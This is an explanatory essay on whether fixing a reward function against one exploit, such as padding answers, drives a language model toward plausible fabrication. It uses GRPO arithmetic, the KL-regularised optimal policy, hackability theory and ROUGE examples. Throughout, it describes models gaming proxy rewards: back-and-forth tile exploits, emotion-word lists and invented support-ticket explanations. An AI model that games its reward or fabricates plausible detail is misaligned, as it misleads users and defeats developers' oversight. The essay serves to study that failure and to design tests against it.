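# Does fixing a reward function to block one exploit push a language model toward plausible but false output?

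## What does it mean for a reward fix to push a model toward false output?

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, and models regularly earn high scores in easy ways that nobody intended. The usual remedy is to change the scoring so that the easy way no longer earns a high score. The model may then do the intended work, or it may invent content that the new scoring still rewards. If the original exploit was padding, invented content would be worse, because readers can see that an answer is bloated but often can't tell that it is false.

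In a hypothetical example, a software company trains a model to answer support tickets. Nobody has time to read thousands of practice answers, so a formula scores them, giving points for length and for product terms. After a while the answers run to eight paragraphs, restate the customer's question twice and repeat "billing" and "invoice" throughout. The company adds a penalty for padding, and the answers get shorter but also oddly specific. For example, the model writes that the second March charge comes from a tax recalculation on 4 March and will reverse within five working days, but there was no recalculation and the company has no five-day rule.

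The first half of this story has happened in practice. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names emotions in free text earned reward for matching the words in a reference answer. It began to produce long lists of emotion words, because each extra word was another chance of a match, so the researchers added length penalties. The second half, in which a penalty like this leads a model to make things up, needs evidence.

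### How the reward changes the model

The model in training is a policy: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. The reward function is the procedure that turns an output into a number. A common way to connect the two is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used for its reasoning model R1, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the current policy, scores them all, and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

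$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. A further penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the effect of an answer's score depends mostly on how it compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal fades. Training can favour an answer only if it is sampled, so the policy must already give it some probability.

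Some made-up numbers for the support ticket show what this does to a penalty on padding.

| Answer in the group | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, eight paragraphs | 0.9 | +1.10 | 0.3 | −0.65 |
| Short, specific, invented | 0.8 | +0.73 | 0.8 | +1.53 |
| Short, correct, fewer product terms | 0.5 | −0.37 | 0.5 | +0.22 |
| "I don't know; a colleague will check" | 0.2 | −1.46 | 0.2 | −1.09 |

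The penalty leaves the invented answer's reward at 0.8, but its advantage doubles because the reward of its strongest competitor has fallen sharply. The correct answer's advantage also rises, from negative to positive. The invented answer has the higher advantage in this example only because prose that claims to know the cause contains more product terms than the correct answer does. If the correct answer's reward were 0.9, it would have the higher advantage instead. The example doesn't explain why real reward functions might resemble the table.

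### Proxy rewards and what it means to hack one

A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for the thing the developers want, which theorists call the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what goes wrong between the two. Write $J(\pi)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

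$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, there is some switch of policy that raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner, while a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but it can't reverse a ranking this way. Roughly, an omission is harmless as long as the omitted items together do not outweigh any single item the proxy counts. In the ticket case, the reward omits truth, which outweighs the length and product terms by a wide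 margin.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if any switch between policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never make that switch. They prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so nearly every reward function in use would count as hackable. Over a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, according to their companion theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form. Calling a particular reward function "hackable" is therefore a weak criticism. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead measures reward hacking against a base policy, so a policy counts as hacking when its true reward falls below the base policy's. This suits the present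 question better because a push toward false output is a change from some starting policy.

Here, an exploit is a way of scoring well on the proxy reward without doing what the developers wanted, and reward hacking is the use of an exploit. A reward fix is a change to the reward function meant to stop one known exploit from earning a high reward. Displacement occurs when a reward fix causes a model to switch from the blocked exploit to another. Most of the difficulty in identifying displacement is showing that the fix caused the switch.

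### Error, fabrication and lie

Fabrication means presenting specific content as fact when it has no basis in the source, in the world or in the model's own actions. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the first author's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July (or 7 March, depending on how one reads the date), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. A model with some basis for its answer would hardly give three different dates.

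An honest error starts from real information but misstates it, as when the support model finds "ten days" on the company's help page and writes "ten working days". In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) makes a usable distinction for citations: a real paper with the wrong year is an ordinary error, but a real title paired with another paper's authors is a fabrication, because the reference identifies a work that does not exist.

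A lie requires more than either of these, because the speaker must believe one thing and assert another in order to mislead. An invented refund rule doesn't establish that a model did this. Naboulsi disclaims any finding of deception and points out that a model could produce a fake reference without representing the difference between real and invented ones. "Fabrication" here does not imply intent.

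False output is also different from unsupported output. An answer is grounded if a supplied document or reliable knowledge supports it. Suppose the company's help page gives a refund period of ten days, but the period is now seven. If a model has only the old page to go on, a check against that page will accept the wrong answer, "ten days", and reject a correct guess of "seven days". Researchers use both standards. Kalai and colleagues note that some define hallucination as plausible falsehood and others as output without grounding in the prompt or the training data. A result under one standard does not automatically hold under the other, though the two will usually agree because a guess has far more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, where 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

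The falsehoods that matter here are plausible ones. A garbled answer fails a format check, an off-topic one fails a keyword check, and a padded one fails the new penalty. A false answer about a tax recalculation on 4 March passes all three and fails only when it is compared with what happened. That comparison also takes the most work, and Naboulsi argues that preference-based training pipelines mostly skip it. He adds that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not look up the reference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem as compression. A reward function reduces many properties to one number, so very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and inventing an argument, can get the same score. Tone is little help in spotting false answers either, since three quarters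 of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) contained no hedge.

### Three claims in one sentence

To say that a reward fix pushes a model toward fabrication is to make three claims at once:

- exploits move when developers block them;
- they move toward fabrication;
- the fix causes the move.

People tend to offer evidence for one as if it settled the others.

Penalizing an exploit can stop it without pushing the model toward another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a coding task in which cheating always required the model to edit a file, so simply comparing the files caught every case. A penalty on detected cheating kept it near zero while real performance held up. Penalizing length to discourage padding is different because it removes one way of looking thorough but leaves others, so the model could still switch to a second exploit.

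However, a model can exploit a reward without making anything up. The support model could copy sentences from the ticket, use stock phrases that are true of every customer, or answer only the easy half of the question. If the formula rewards a polite refusal, the model could refuse every time, which would be truthful but useless. A study that finds a new exploit after a fix has shown that the model's behavior changed, but it has shown a shift toward fabrication only if someone checked the new answers against the facts and found more fabrication than before.

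Showing that a fix caused false output requires comparing training with and without the fix, and researchers seldom have that comparison. If the ticket company added a penalty in week six and the invented rules appeared in week eight, the two extra weeks of training could also explain them. Wang and colleagues hypothesise in a survey that, even without a fix, policies first exploit surface features such as length and later, under continued optimisation, turn to fabricated reasoning. The survey doesn't measure when this happens, but the possibility makes a before-and-after record ambiguous. A clean test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, apply the fix to one, train both for the same number of steps and count the fabrications in each. Naboulsi, whose own study compares finished models, likewise says that proving the reward causes fabrication requires changing the reward during training.

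### What else could explain it

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model does not know the answer. This explains why the answer is wrong, but not why the model gives a date instead of saying that it has none, and a reward can change that choice. Still, no reward function can get a correct billing history from a model that has never seen it. Kalai and colleagues show that some of these errors have a statistical cause. Even with error-free training data, a model fresh from pretraining (the initial stage, in which it learns to imitate a large body of text) should hallucinate on at least the share of facts that appear only once in that data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on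 every input. If ignorance were the whole explanation, fabrication should follow the difficulty of the question, and changing the reward should make little difference to it.

The fabrication may also have been there all along, hidden by padding. Suppose the old answers had twenty sentences, two of them invented, and the new ones have five, still with two invented. The invented share has risen from 10% to 40%, but the number of inventions per answer has not changed. A reviewer skimming the longer answers could easily have missed both. Alternatively, the old answers may have contained fewer inventions because filler makes almost no claims that could be false. In that case the fix really would increase the number of false statements, but the earlier low count was never a sign of accuracy. Naboulsi gives a similar warning about models that have had only pretraining, which produce few fake citations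 partly because they produce few citations. Reporting only a rate per sentence, or only a count per answer, is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Training of any kind might also raise fabrication, even without a fix. In the table of made-up rewards, the invented answer had a positive advantage before the penalty was added, so its probability was due to rise anyway. Training without a reward can have the same effect. In the models Naboulsi examined, most of the increase in fake citations was present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers. He also suggests instruction-following as an alternative explanation to reward hacking. A model that has become better at doing what people ask will supply sources on request, whether or not it can check them. If the company's standing instructions tell the model to give every customer a specific cause, an obedient model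 will give one under both the old reward function and the new one.

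## Why would a model turn to fabrication instead of doing the task?

The advantages calculated for the support ticket describe one step of training. A standard result in reinforcement learning describes where many such steps lead. It gives the best policy when training rewards the model for its answers but penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. We can use this result to calculate how fabrication changes when only the reward for filler changes.

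### The best policy under a drift penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives the answer $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained policy gives it, and let $R(y)$ be its reward. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and large if the policy often gives answers that the starting model hardly ever gave. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a small $\beta$ allows the reward to be optimised more aggressively.

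The policy that maximises this expression is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Vary each $\pi(y)$ while holding the total at 1. At the maximum, every answer must satisfy

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

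with the same constant $\lambda$ for all of them, and solving for $\pi(y)$ yields the formula. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its form to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

In words, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales. Dividing the formula for one answer $a$ by the formula for another answer $b$ removes $Z$:

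$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

The right side of the equation includes no answers other than $a$ and $b$, so if $a$ is a false answer and $b$ a true one, a penalty on filler can't change the ratio between them. If both earn the same reward, the ratio remains the same as in the starting model.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose the ticket model initially gives filler 20% of the time, a fabricated answer 30%, a true answer 10% and an abstention ("I don't know") 40%. The reward function gives 1 for anything that looks like a full answer and 0 for an abstention, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The factor is $\exp(2)\approx 7.39$ for a reward of 1 and 1 for a reward of 0. Multiplying each starting share by its factor gives 1.48 for filler, 2.22 for fabrication, 0.74 for truth and 0.40 for abstention, which add up to 4.83. Dividing by that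 total gives the second row of the table. The rows below it show three possible fixes.

| Policy | Filler | Fabricated | True | Abstention | False answers per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Trained on the original reward | 31% | 46% | 15% | 8% | 3.0 |
| Filler earns 0 | 6% | 62% | 21% | 11% | 3.0 |
| Filler earns 0, and a check halves the expected reward for fabrication | 9% | 38% | 34% | 19% | 1.1 |
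| Only answers that name a source earn 1 | 8% | 66% | 9% | 17% | 6.9 |

When filler earns no reward, the total falls from 4.83 to 3.56, so every other answer's share grows by the same factor, about 1.36. Fabrication gains the most percentage points, rising from 46% to 62%, only because it started with the largest share. True answers also rise, from 15% to 21%. A company that tracked only filler and correct answers would see both improve and conclude that the fix had worked, even though a larger share of customers would be receiving invented explanations.

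When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is lowered to $\beta=0.1$, the penalty on filler leaves almost nothing except fabricated and true answers, at 75% and 25%, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model supports.

Only a difference in reward between fabricated and true answers can change that ratio. Suppose the company adds a check that catches each fabricated answer half the time and gives no reward to the ones it catches. Fabricated answers now receive an average reward of 0.5, their share drops to 38%, and the share of true answers rises to 34%. Fabricated answers remain slightly more common because overcoming their initial 3-to-1 lead at this $\beta$ takes a reward gap of more than $0.5\times\ln 3\approx 0.55$, and the check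 creates a gap of 0.5. This result assumes that the check misses at random. If it always catches the same half of the fabrications (false refund rules, say, but never false tax recalculations), the fabricated share ends at 48%, nearly all of it the kind that the check misses.

A fix can also raise the ratio of false to true answers when the new reward doesn't depend on truth. Suppose the company decides that padded answers are bad because they are vague, and rewards only answers that name a source, such as "the billing log of 4 March". Fabricated answers make up 30% of the starting model's output, and true answers 10%. Suppose fabricated answers that name a source make up 20% of the output, since an invented answer can include an invented log, and true answers that name one make up only 2%. Among answers that name a source, false ones then outnumber true ones by 10 to 1 both before and after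 training, whereas the ratio among answers the old reward favored was 3 to 1. Some unsourced answers survive training at this $\beta$, so the final ratio over all answers is about 7 to 1, and it approaches 10 to 1 as $\beta$ shrinks. True answers fall from 10% of the output to 9%.

These percentages depend on invented starting probabilities, and a model that starts with more true answers than false ones would do much better after the same fixes. The arithmetic still shows two effects that are easy to confuse. Removing the reward for filler raises the share of all answers that are fabricated, but the share of specific answers that are false stays at 75%. Requiring a feature that is more common in false answers raises both shares.

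### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an end point that training may never reach. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as reducing the KL divergence between the current policy and $\pi^*$. Developers stop after a set number of steps, so the final policy also depends on the route it took towards $\pi^*$.

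During training, the ratio of fabricated to true answers can move away from 3 to 1. In the simplest possible policy, with one adjustable score per answer, the push on an answer's score is its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The drift penalty contributes nothing at the first step because the policy has not drifted yet. Under the original reward the average is 0.6, so the push is $0.3\times 0.4=0.12$ for the fabricated answer and $0.1\times 0.4=0.04$ for the true one. When filler earns 0, the average falls to 0.4 and the pushes become 0.18 and 0.06. The fabricated answer pulls ahead in both cases because it is more common, but it does so 50% faster with the fix. Training that ran long enough would bring the ratio back to 3 to 1, but training that stops early might not. So a fix with no connection to truth could have an effect that the end-point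 formula does not show, worsening the ratio for a while.

Two papers give reasons to expect a lasting imbalance. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward itself creates the pressure to concentrate on a few outcomes, while the drift penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards of 0 or 1. A language model can easily learn to put nearly all its probability on one acceptable output, but it may be unable to represent the formula's exact mixture, so with a small $\beta$ training tends toward the single output. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't cover whether the surviving output would be true, although the obvious guess is that the one with a threefold head start would survive.

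The formula also assumes that training finds every answer to which $p_0$ gives some probability, but GRPO learns only from answers it samples. In a group of four, an answer with 10% probability is missing 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), and one with 2% probability, like the true answer that names a source, is missing 92% of the time. If the honest answer requires the model to look up the billing record, read it and write the reply, the starting model may complete that sequence so rarely that no group ever contains it.

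Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed this kind of failure directly. They used GRPO, with groups of four, to train open-weight Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. For two games, they recorded both the reward the model received and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, Boat Race, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao call completing laps the globally optimal policy, but the models never sampled it, so training could not reinforce it.

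Before training, the same models had scored near the floor, with no comparable gap between the two scores, which supports the paper's conclusion that training on the reward produced the gap. In another game, where the model can take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present, a prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. A small bonus for randomness changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the outputs incoherent. The experiment is limited as evidence about fabrication after a reward fix, because it involved no fix, stepping back and forth over a tile isn't fabrication, and the Boat Race run with the largest model stopped before it had fully converged. But it does show that a model can miss the intended solution even when that solution would earn a high reward.

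### Why exploits move

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general worry "nearest unblocked strategy", in an entry of that title in the online encyclopedia Arbital. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy and find it planning to give them heroin. They penalise administering heroin, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every listed drug, and it begins to design an unlisted one. After further bans, it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and later to run an advertising campaign encouraging voluntary use. Each time, the best remaining option is the unpenalised plan most similar to the old one.

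The entry lists three conditions under which this should happen. Some process must be searching for options that satisfy a criterion, there must be too many options for anyone to list all those similar to a banned one, and the programmers must lack an exact definition of success. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because one can check every square, and chess fails the third because checkmate is exactly defined. Training a language model on a proxy reward plausibly meets all three. The optimiser does the searching, so the model itself doesn't need to plan anything for the argument to hold.

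Yudkowsky's story gives weaker support to the idea that exploits move toward fabrication. The answer most similar to a padded one is another padded one, such as one that restates the customer's question in new words to avoid a repetition penalty. In the formula, an answer's share depends on its starting probability and its reward, not on its similarity to the blocked exploit. The four-answer model moves toward fabrication because it already fabricated often and the reward function still rewarded it. The AI in Yudkowsky's story also grows more capable between penalties, while a model that trains for a few more weeks under a new reward may not.

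*AffectGPT-RL* uses ad hoc length penalties. One reader commented under the entry that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something subject to ad hoc penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". That forecast is wrong for today's models, though it may still hold for very advanced AI.

### What happens to the things nobody measures

Economists have studied a human version of the problem for decades. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that writing reward functions closely resembles the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expected the teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom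 and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her classes answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

Their model of a building contractor shows how strong the effect can be. The contractor divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. The burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, and a job done with no care at all is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, gives the contractor a reason to shift all effort to finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a flat fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

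The result depends on assumptions that may not carry over to language models. One is that the contractor will do a fair amount of work for a flat fee, since some work is pleasant. For a model, the equivalent is what the starting policy already does. If a true answer is worth +1, a fabricated one −1 and the other two kinds 0, the shares in the table give an average of −0.20 for the starting model, −0.31 after training on the original reward and −0.42 after training with the penalty on filler. The starting model therefore scores better than either of these trained versions, just as the flat fee does better in the contractor's case. Training with the truth check scores highest, at about −0.04.

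The argument also assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if work on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measurable task gets stronger. If the ticket model can open the billing record, it finds the true cause and the product terms together, so rewarding product terms may encourage accuracy. Without access to the record, it can produce the terms only by guessing. A language model also doesn't dislike effort. The nearest equivalent in the penalised reward is the penalty on drift, which lowers the reward for answers the starting model rarely gives.

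Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply the argument to artificial agents in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the robot's reward counts only $J$ of them, with $J<L$, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still shift resources from an uncounted attribute to a counted one. A second theorem gives the conditions under which this makes people arbitrarily worse off than at the start. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some uncounted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

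The ticket company's reward doesn't count truth, either before or after the penalty on padding. If the theorem applied directly, truth would end at its minimum in both cases. But in the four-answer example, the share of true answers rises from 10% to 21%, because true answers earn full reward there and gain along with the false ones. Their share falls only under the rule about naming a source, where the rewarded feature and truth diverge. Leaving truth out of the reward is therefore not enough to reduce it unless truth also uses up something that the rewarded features need, such as space in a short answer.

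Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also provide a theoretical case for fixing rewards. Suppose the designer can keep revising the proxy so that it always counts the attributes whose improvement currently does people the most good for the resources it uses. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between revisions and never wastes resources, each revision makes people better off. A reward fix is a revision of this kind. For a model that has stopped padding and started inventing, the attribute that matters most is accuracy, so the next revision should count accuracy rather than add another rule about form. The theorem assumes that the designer can put any chosen attribute into the reward, but the ticket company had no time to measure accuracy.

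### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy sets a stricter standard for a fix. In the values above, developers rate truth at +1, filler and abstention at 0, and fabrication at −1. Among policies that always give one kind of answer, a proxy is unhackable if it never strictly reverses this ranking. So fabrication must score no higher than filler or abstention, and neither of those may score higher than truth. The reward fix that sets filler to 0 leaves fabrication at 1 and abstention at 0, so the proxy stays hackable. A fix that rewarded fabrication and abstention equally could pass, but it would require some way of recognising fabrication.

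Language models sample their answers at random, so the theorem about randomised policies applies to them, and it implies that almost every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score close to the proxy's maximum doesn't help. They conclude that developers must limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. The drift penalty is one way to limit optimisation. They add that some behaviours that would separate the proxy from the true reward are so complex that training is unlikely to come across them.

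Invented detail is hardly complex, and in the ticket example it is the model's most common output other than abstention. But this is an assumption about the starting model, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang and colleagues, the Fudan University group whose survey describes reward functions as compression, build the idea into a general account that they call the proxy compression hypothesis. They write $z$ for the many features that people care about, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and describe the evaluator as a function

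$$e(x,y)=C(z;x,y),$$

in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $C$ the compression. Outputs with the same score form an equivalence class. The account adds two further forces. Training searches hard for high scores, which pushes policies into regions where the score and the real goal disagree. Policies and evaluators also adapt to each other during training, and their shared blind spots can become stable.

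According to the survey, a policy shifts toward fabricated reasoning once training discovers that fabrication is "cheaper, more stable, or more generalizable under the proxy". Equal scores alone do not produce this shift. In the formula, answers in the same equivalence class have equal rewards and keep their starting proportions, so compression explains why training fails to remove fabrication but not why fabrication would become more common relative to true answers. That explanation depends on what "cheaper" means, which varies by task. A false sentence takes no fewer computing steps to write than a true one of the same length, and an ordinary reward doesn't penalize computation anyway. But where the honest route involves several searches and a long calculation, each of which can fail, an invented result reaches the reward more reliably, so fabrication earns more on average and training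 will favour it.

The account remains a hypothesis. The survey shows that other people's experiments on padding, flattery and unfaithful reasoning fit one description, but it has no experiment that varies the amount of compression and measures fabrication. At one point it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimisation with limited information, but the success of the file comparison in *Countdown-Code* suggests that a good measurement can settle a particular case.

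### A test that could separate the explanations

Adding a truth check to the comparison of training with and without the fix would help separate these explanations. The check would lower the reward for answers that a fact-checker finds false. Researchers would train the same starting model under four rewards: the original, the original with the fix, the original with the truth check, and the original with both. All four runs would use the same prompts, random seeds, and number of steps. Comparing the two runs with the truth check would show whether the fix still matters once true and false answers receive different rewards.

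They would need to report fabrication both as a share of all answers and as a share of substantive answers, meaning those that commit to a specific claim. Filler and abstentions count only in the denominator of the first share. The four-answer example gives these figures for the end of training.

| Reward | Fabricated, share of all answers | Fabricated, share of substantive answers |
|---|---|---|
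| Original | 46% | 75% |
| With filler earning 0 | 62% | 75% |
| With the truth check | 24% | 52% |
| With both | 38% | 52% |

Here the fix adds 16 percentage points to the first measure without the truth check and 14 with it, and adds nothing to the second. That would mean more users receive false answers because the fix removed harmless filler, while the model's specific claims are as reliable as before. If the second measure also rose, the fix would be doing something worse. It might be rewarding a feature that is more common in false answers, or training might be moving toward the more common answer before the drift penalty can counteract it. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by labelling a few thousand of the starting model's outputs, counting how often the newly rewarded feature accompanies a false claim, and tracking that ratio through training.

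The experiment needs several controls for its result to mean anything. The people or programs that count fabrications must be different from those that supply the reward, because the model may have learned to fool the latter. The fix may also change how far the policy drifts in a given number of steps, so the runs should be compared at equal drift as well as after the same number of steps. Prompts that the starting model never answers correctly in a hundred samples belong in a separate group, because every specific answer to them is false whatever the reward. Each reward also needs several seeds, because a single pair of runs could easily show a difference that the fix didn't cause. When Çağatan and Zhao trained their 7-billion-parameter model three times on the game with the absent supervisor, two runs reached a hidden score of about 10 and the third stalled.

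## Why can length, keywords and word overlap not tell true from false?

The four-answer example assumed that a fabricated answer earns the same reward as a true one. Whether that is realistic depends on how developers score text. A person or program has to look something up to find out whether a sentence is true. Counting words, searching for required terms or comparing an answer with a reference text takes a computer almost no time, so developers often use surface metrics like these instead. Such metrics can correlate with truth in ordinary text, and in one set of mathematics experiments, models trained with them did about as well as models trained with correct answers. But the metrics can't distinguish a true sentence from a false one of the same form.

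### Changing one detail

Take a text that contains one factual detail, and let $u$ be the rest of the text. The detail can be true, $T$, or false, $F$. A metric $m$ is insensitive to the detail if

$$m(u,T)=m(u,F)$$

for every $u$. A word count is insensitive to dates, for example, because "1932" and "1923" are one word each. So is a check for headings or a search for the word "bridge".

An insensitive metric may still depend on $u$, but for anyone who has already read $u$, the score contains no further information about the detail:

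$$P(T\mid u,m)=P(T\mid u).$$

Something similar holds for training. Two texts that differ only in the detail earn the same reward, so at the end point of training they keep their starting ratio:

$$\pi^*(T\mid u)=p_0(T\mid u).$$

Suppose the starting model writes many sentences of the form "The bridge opened in [year]" and gets the year right in 30% of them. Rewarding word count, headings and the keyword "bridge" may make such sentences much more common, but the year will still be right in 30% of them after training.

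### A worked example of word overlap

Word overlap is a harder case, because the reference text usually contains some of the facts. ROUGE-L, a score that comes from research on summarisation, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $\ell$ words, the candidate text $n$ words and the reference $k$ words, then precision is $\ell/n$, recall is $\ell/k$, and the usual balanced score combines them as

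$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\ell}{n+k}.$$

The table scores three candidates against the nine-word reference "The bridge opened in 1932 and spans 503 metres". The keyword column counts how many of "bridge", "opened" and "metres" appear in each candidate.

| Candidate | True? | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Keywords | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923 and spans 305 metres | No | 7 | 0.78 | 3 of 3 | 9 |
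| Opened to traffic in 1932, it is 503 metres long | Yes | 5 | 0.53 | 2 of 3 | 10 |
| The bridge opened during 1932 and measures 503 metres | Yes | 7 | 0.78 | 3 of 3 | 9 |

The false candidate beats the true paraphrase on overlap and keywords, and it matches the reference's length exactly. Both of its facts are wrong.

ROUGE-L penalizes any word that differs from the reference, whether the difference is an error or a harmless synonym. In this example, an exact copy of the reference would score 1, and each wrong number or synonym lowers the score by 0.11. So the third candidate, with two synonyms and no errors, ties with the first.

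When the reference doesn't mention the detail, even this weak signal disappears. If the reference were only "The bridge opened in 1932", a candidate that added either "and spans 503 metres" or "and spans 305 metres" would score 0.71. This matters for fabrication because invented details are often ones the reference leaves out.

A keyword list can do better if it contains facts such as "1932" and "503", because the false candidate would miss both. A model could still exploit such a list by naming every year from 1930 to 1935, much as the model in *AffectGPT-RL* listed emotion words. The length penalties that stopped the model from listing emotion words lowered its score only slightly, from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05.

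TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, offers another repair. It collects questions that invite popular misconceptions and supplies both true and false reference answers, so a program can subtract an answer's similarity to the false references from its similarity to the true ones. If the first candidate in the table is used as a false reference, it scores $0.78-1=-0.22$ and the true paraphrase scores $0.53-0.32=0.21$, so the true answer now ranks higher. But a new false sentence with the wrong numbers "1925" and "310" overlaps equally with both references and scores 0, and so does a true but vaguer sentence such as "The bridge opened in the early 1930s". The method works best on falsehoods that somebody wrote down in advance, so it suits well-known misconceptions much better than an invented tax recalculation on 4 March.

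### Word overlap as a test for hallucination

Researchers knew that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was a weak check on accuracy well before reinforcement learning on language models became routine. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had people check one-sentence news summaries against the articles. Most of the summaries contained content that the article didn't support. Scores from a model that tested whether the article entailed the summary matched the human judgments more closely than ROUGE scores did.

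Even so, researchers kept using ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong when testing hallucination detectors, which are programs that try to predict whether a model's answer is wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) replaced ROUGE with a language-model judge that agreed better with people, and the measured performance of some established detectors fell by as much as 45.9%. Simple rules based on the length of the answer also rivalled sophisticated detectors.

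The formula for ROUGE-L may explain why length could seem to detect hallucinations so well. Suppose the question is when the bridge opened and the reference answer is "1932". The one-word reply "1932" scores 1. The reply "It opened to traffic in 1932, after about eight years of construction work" has thirteen words, and only one matches, so it scores $2/14\approx 0.14$. If researchers count everything below 0.3 as a hallucination, they mark this reply wrong whether or not it is true, and a detector that flags long answers appears to have found an error.

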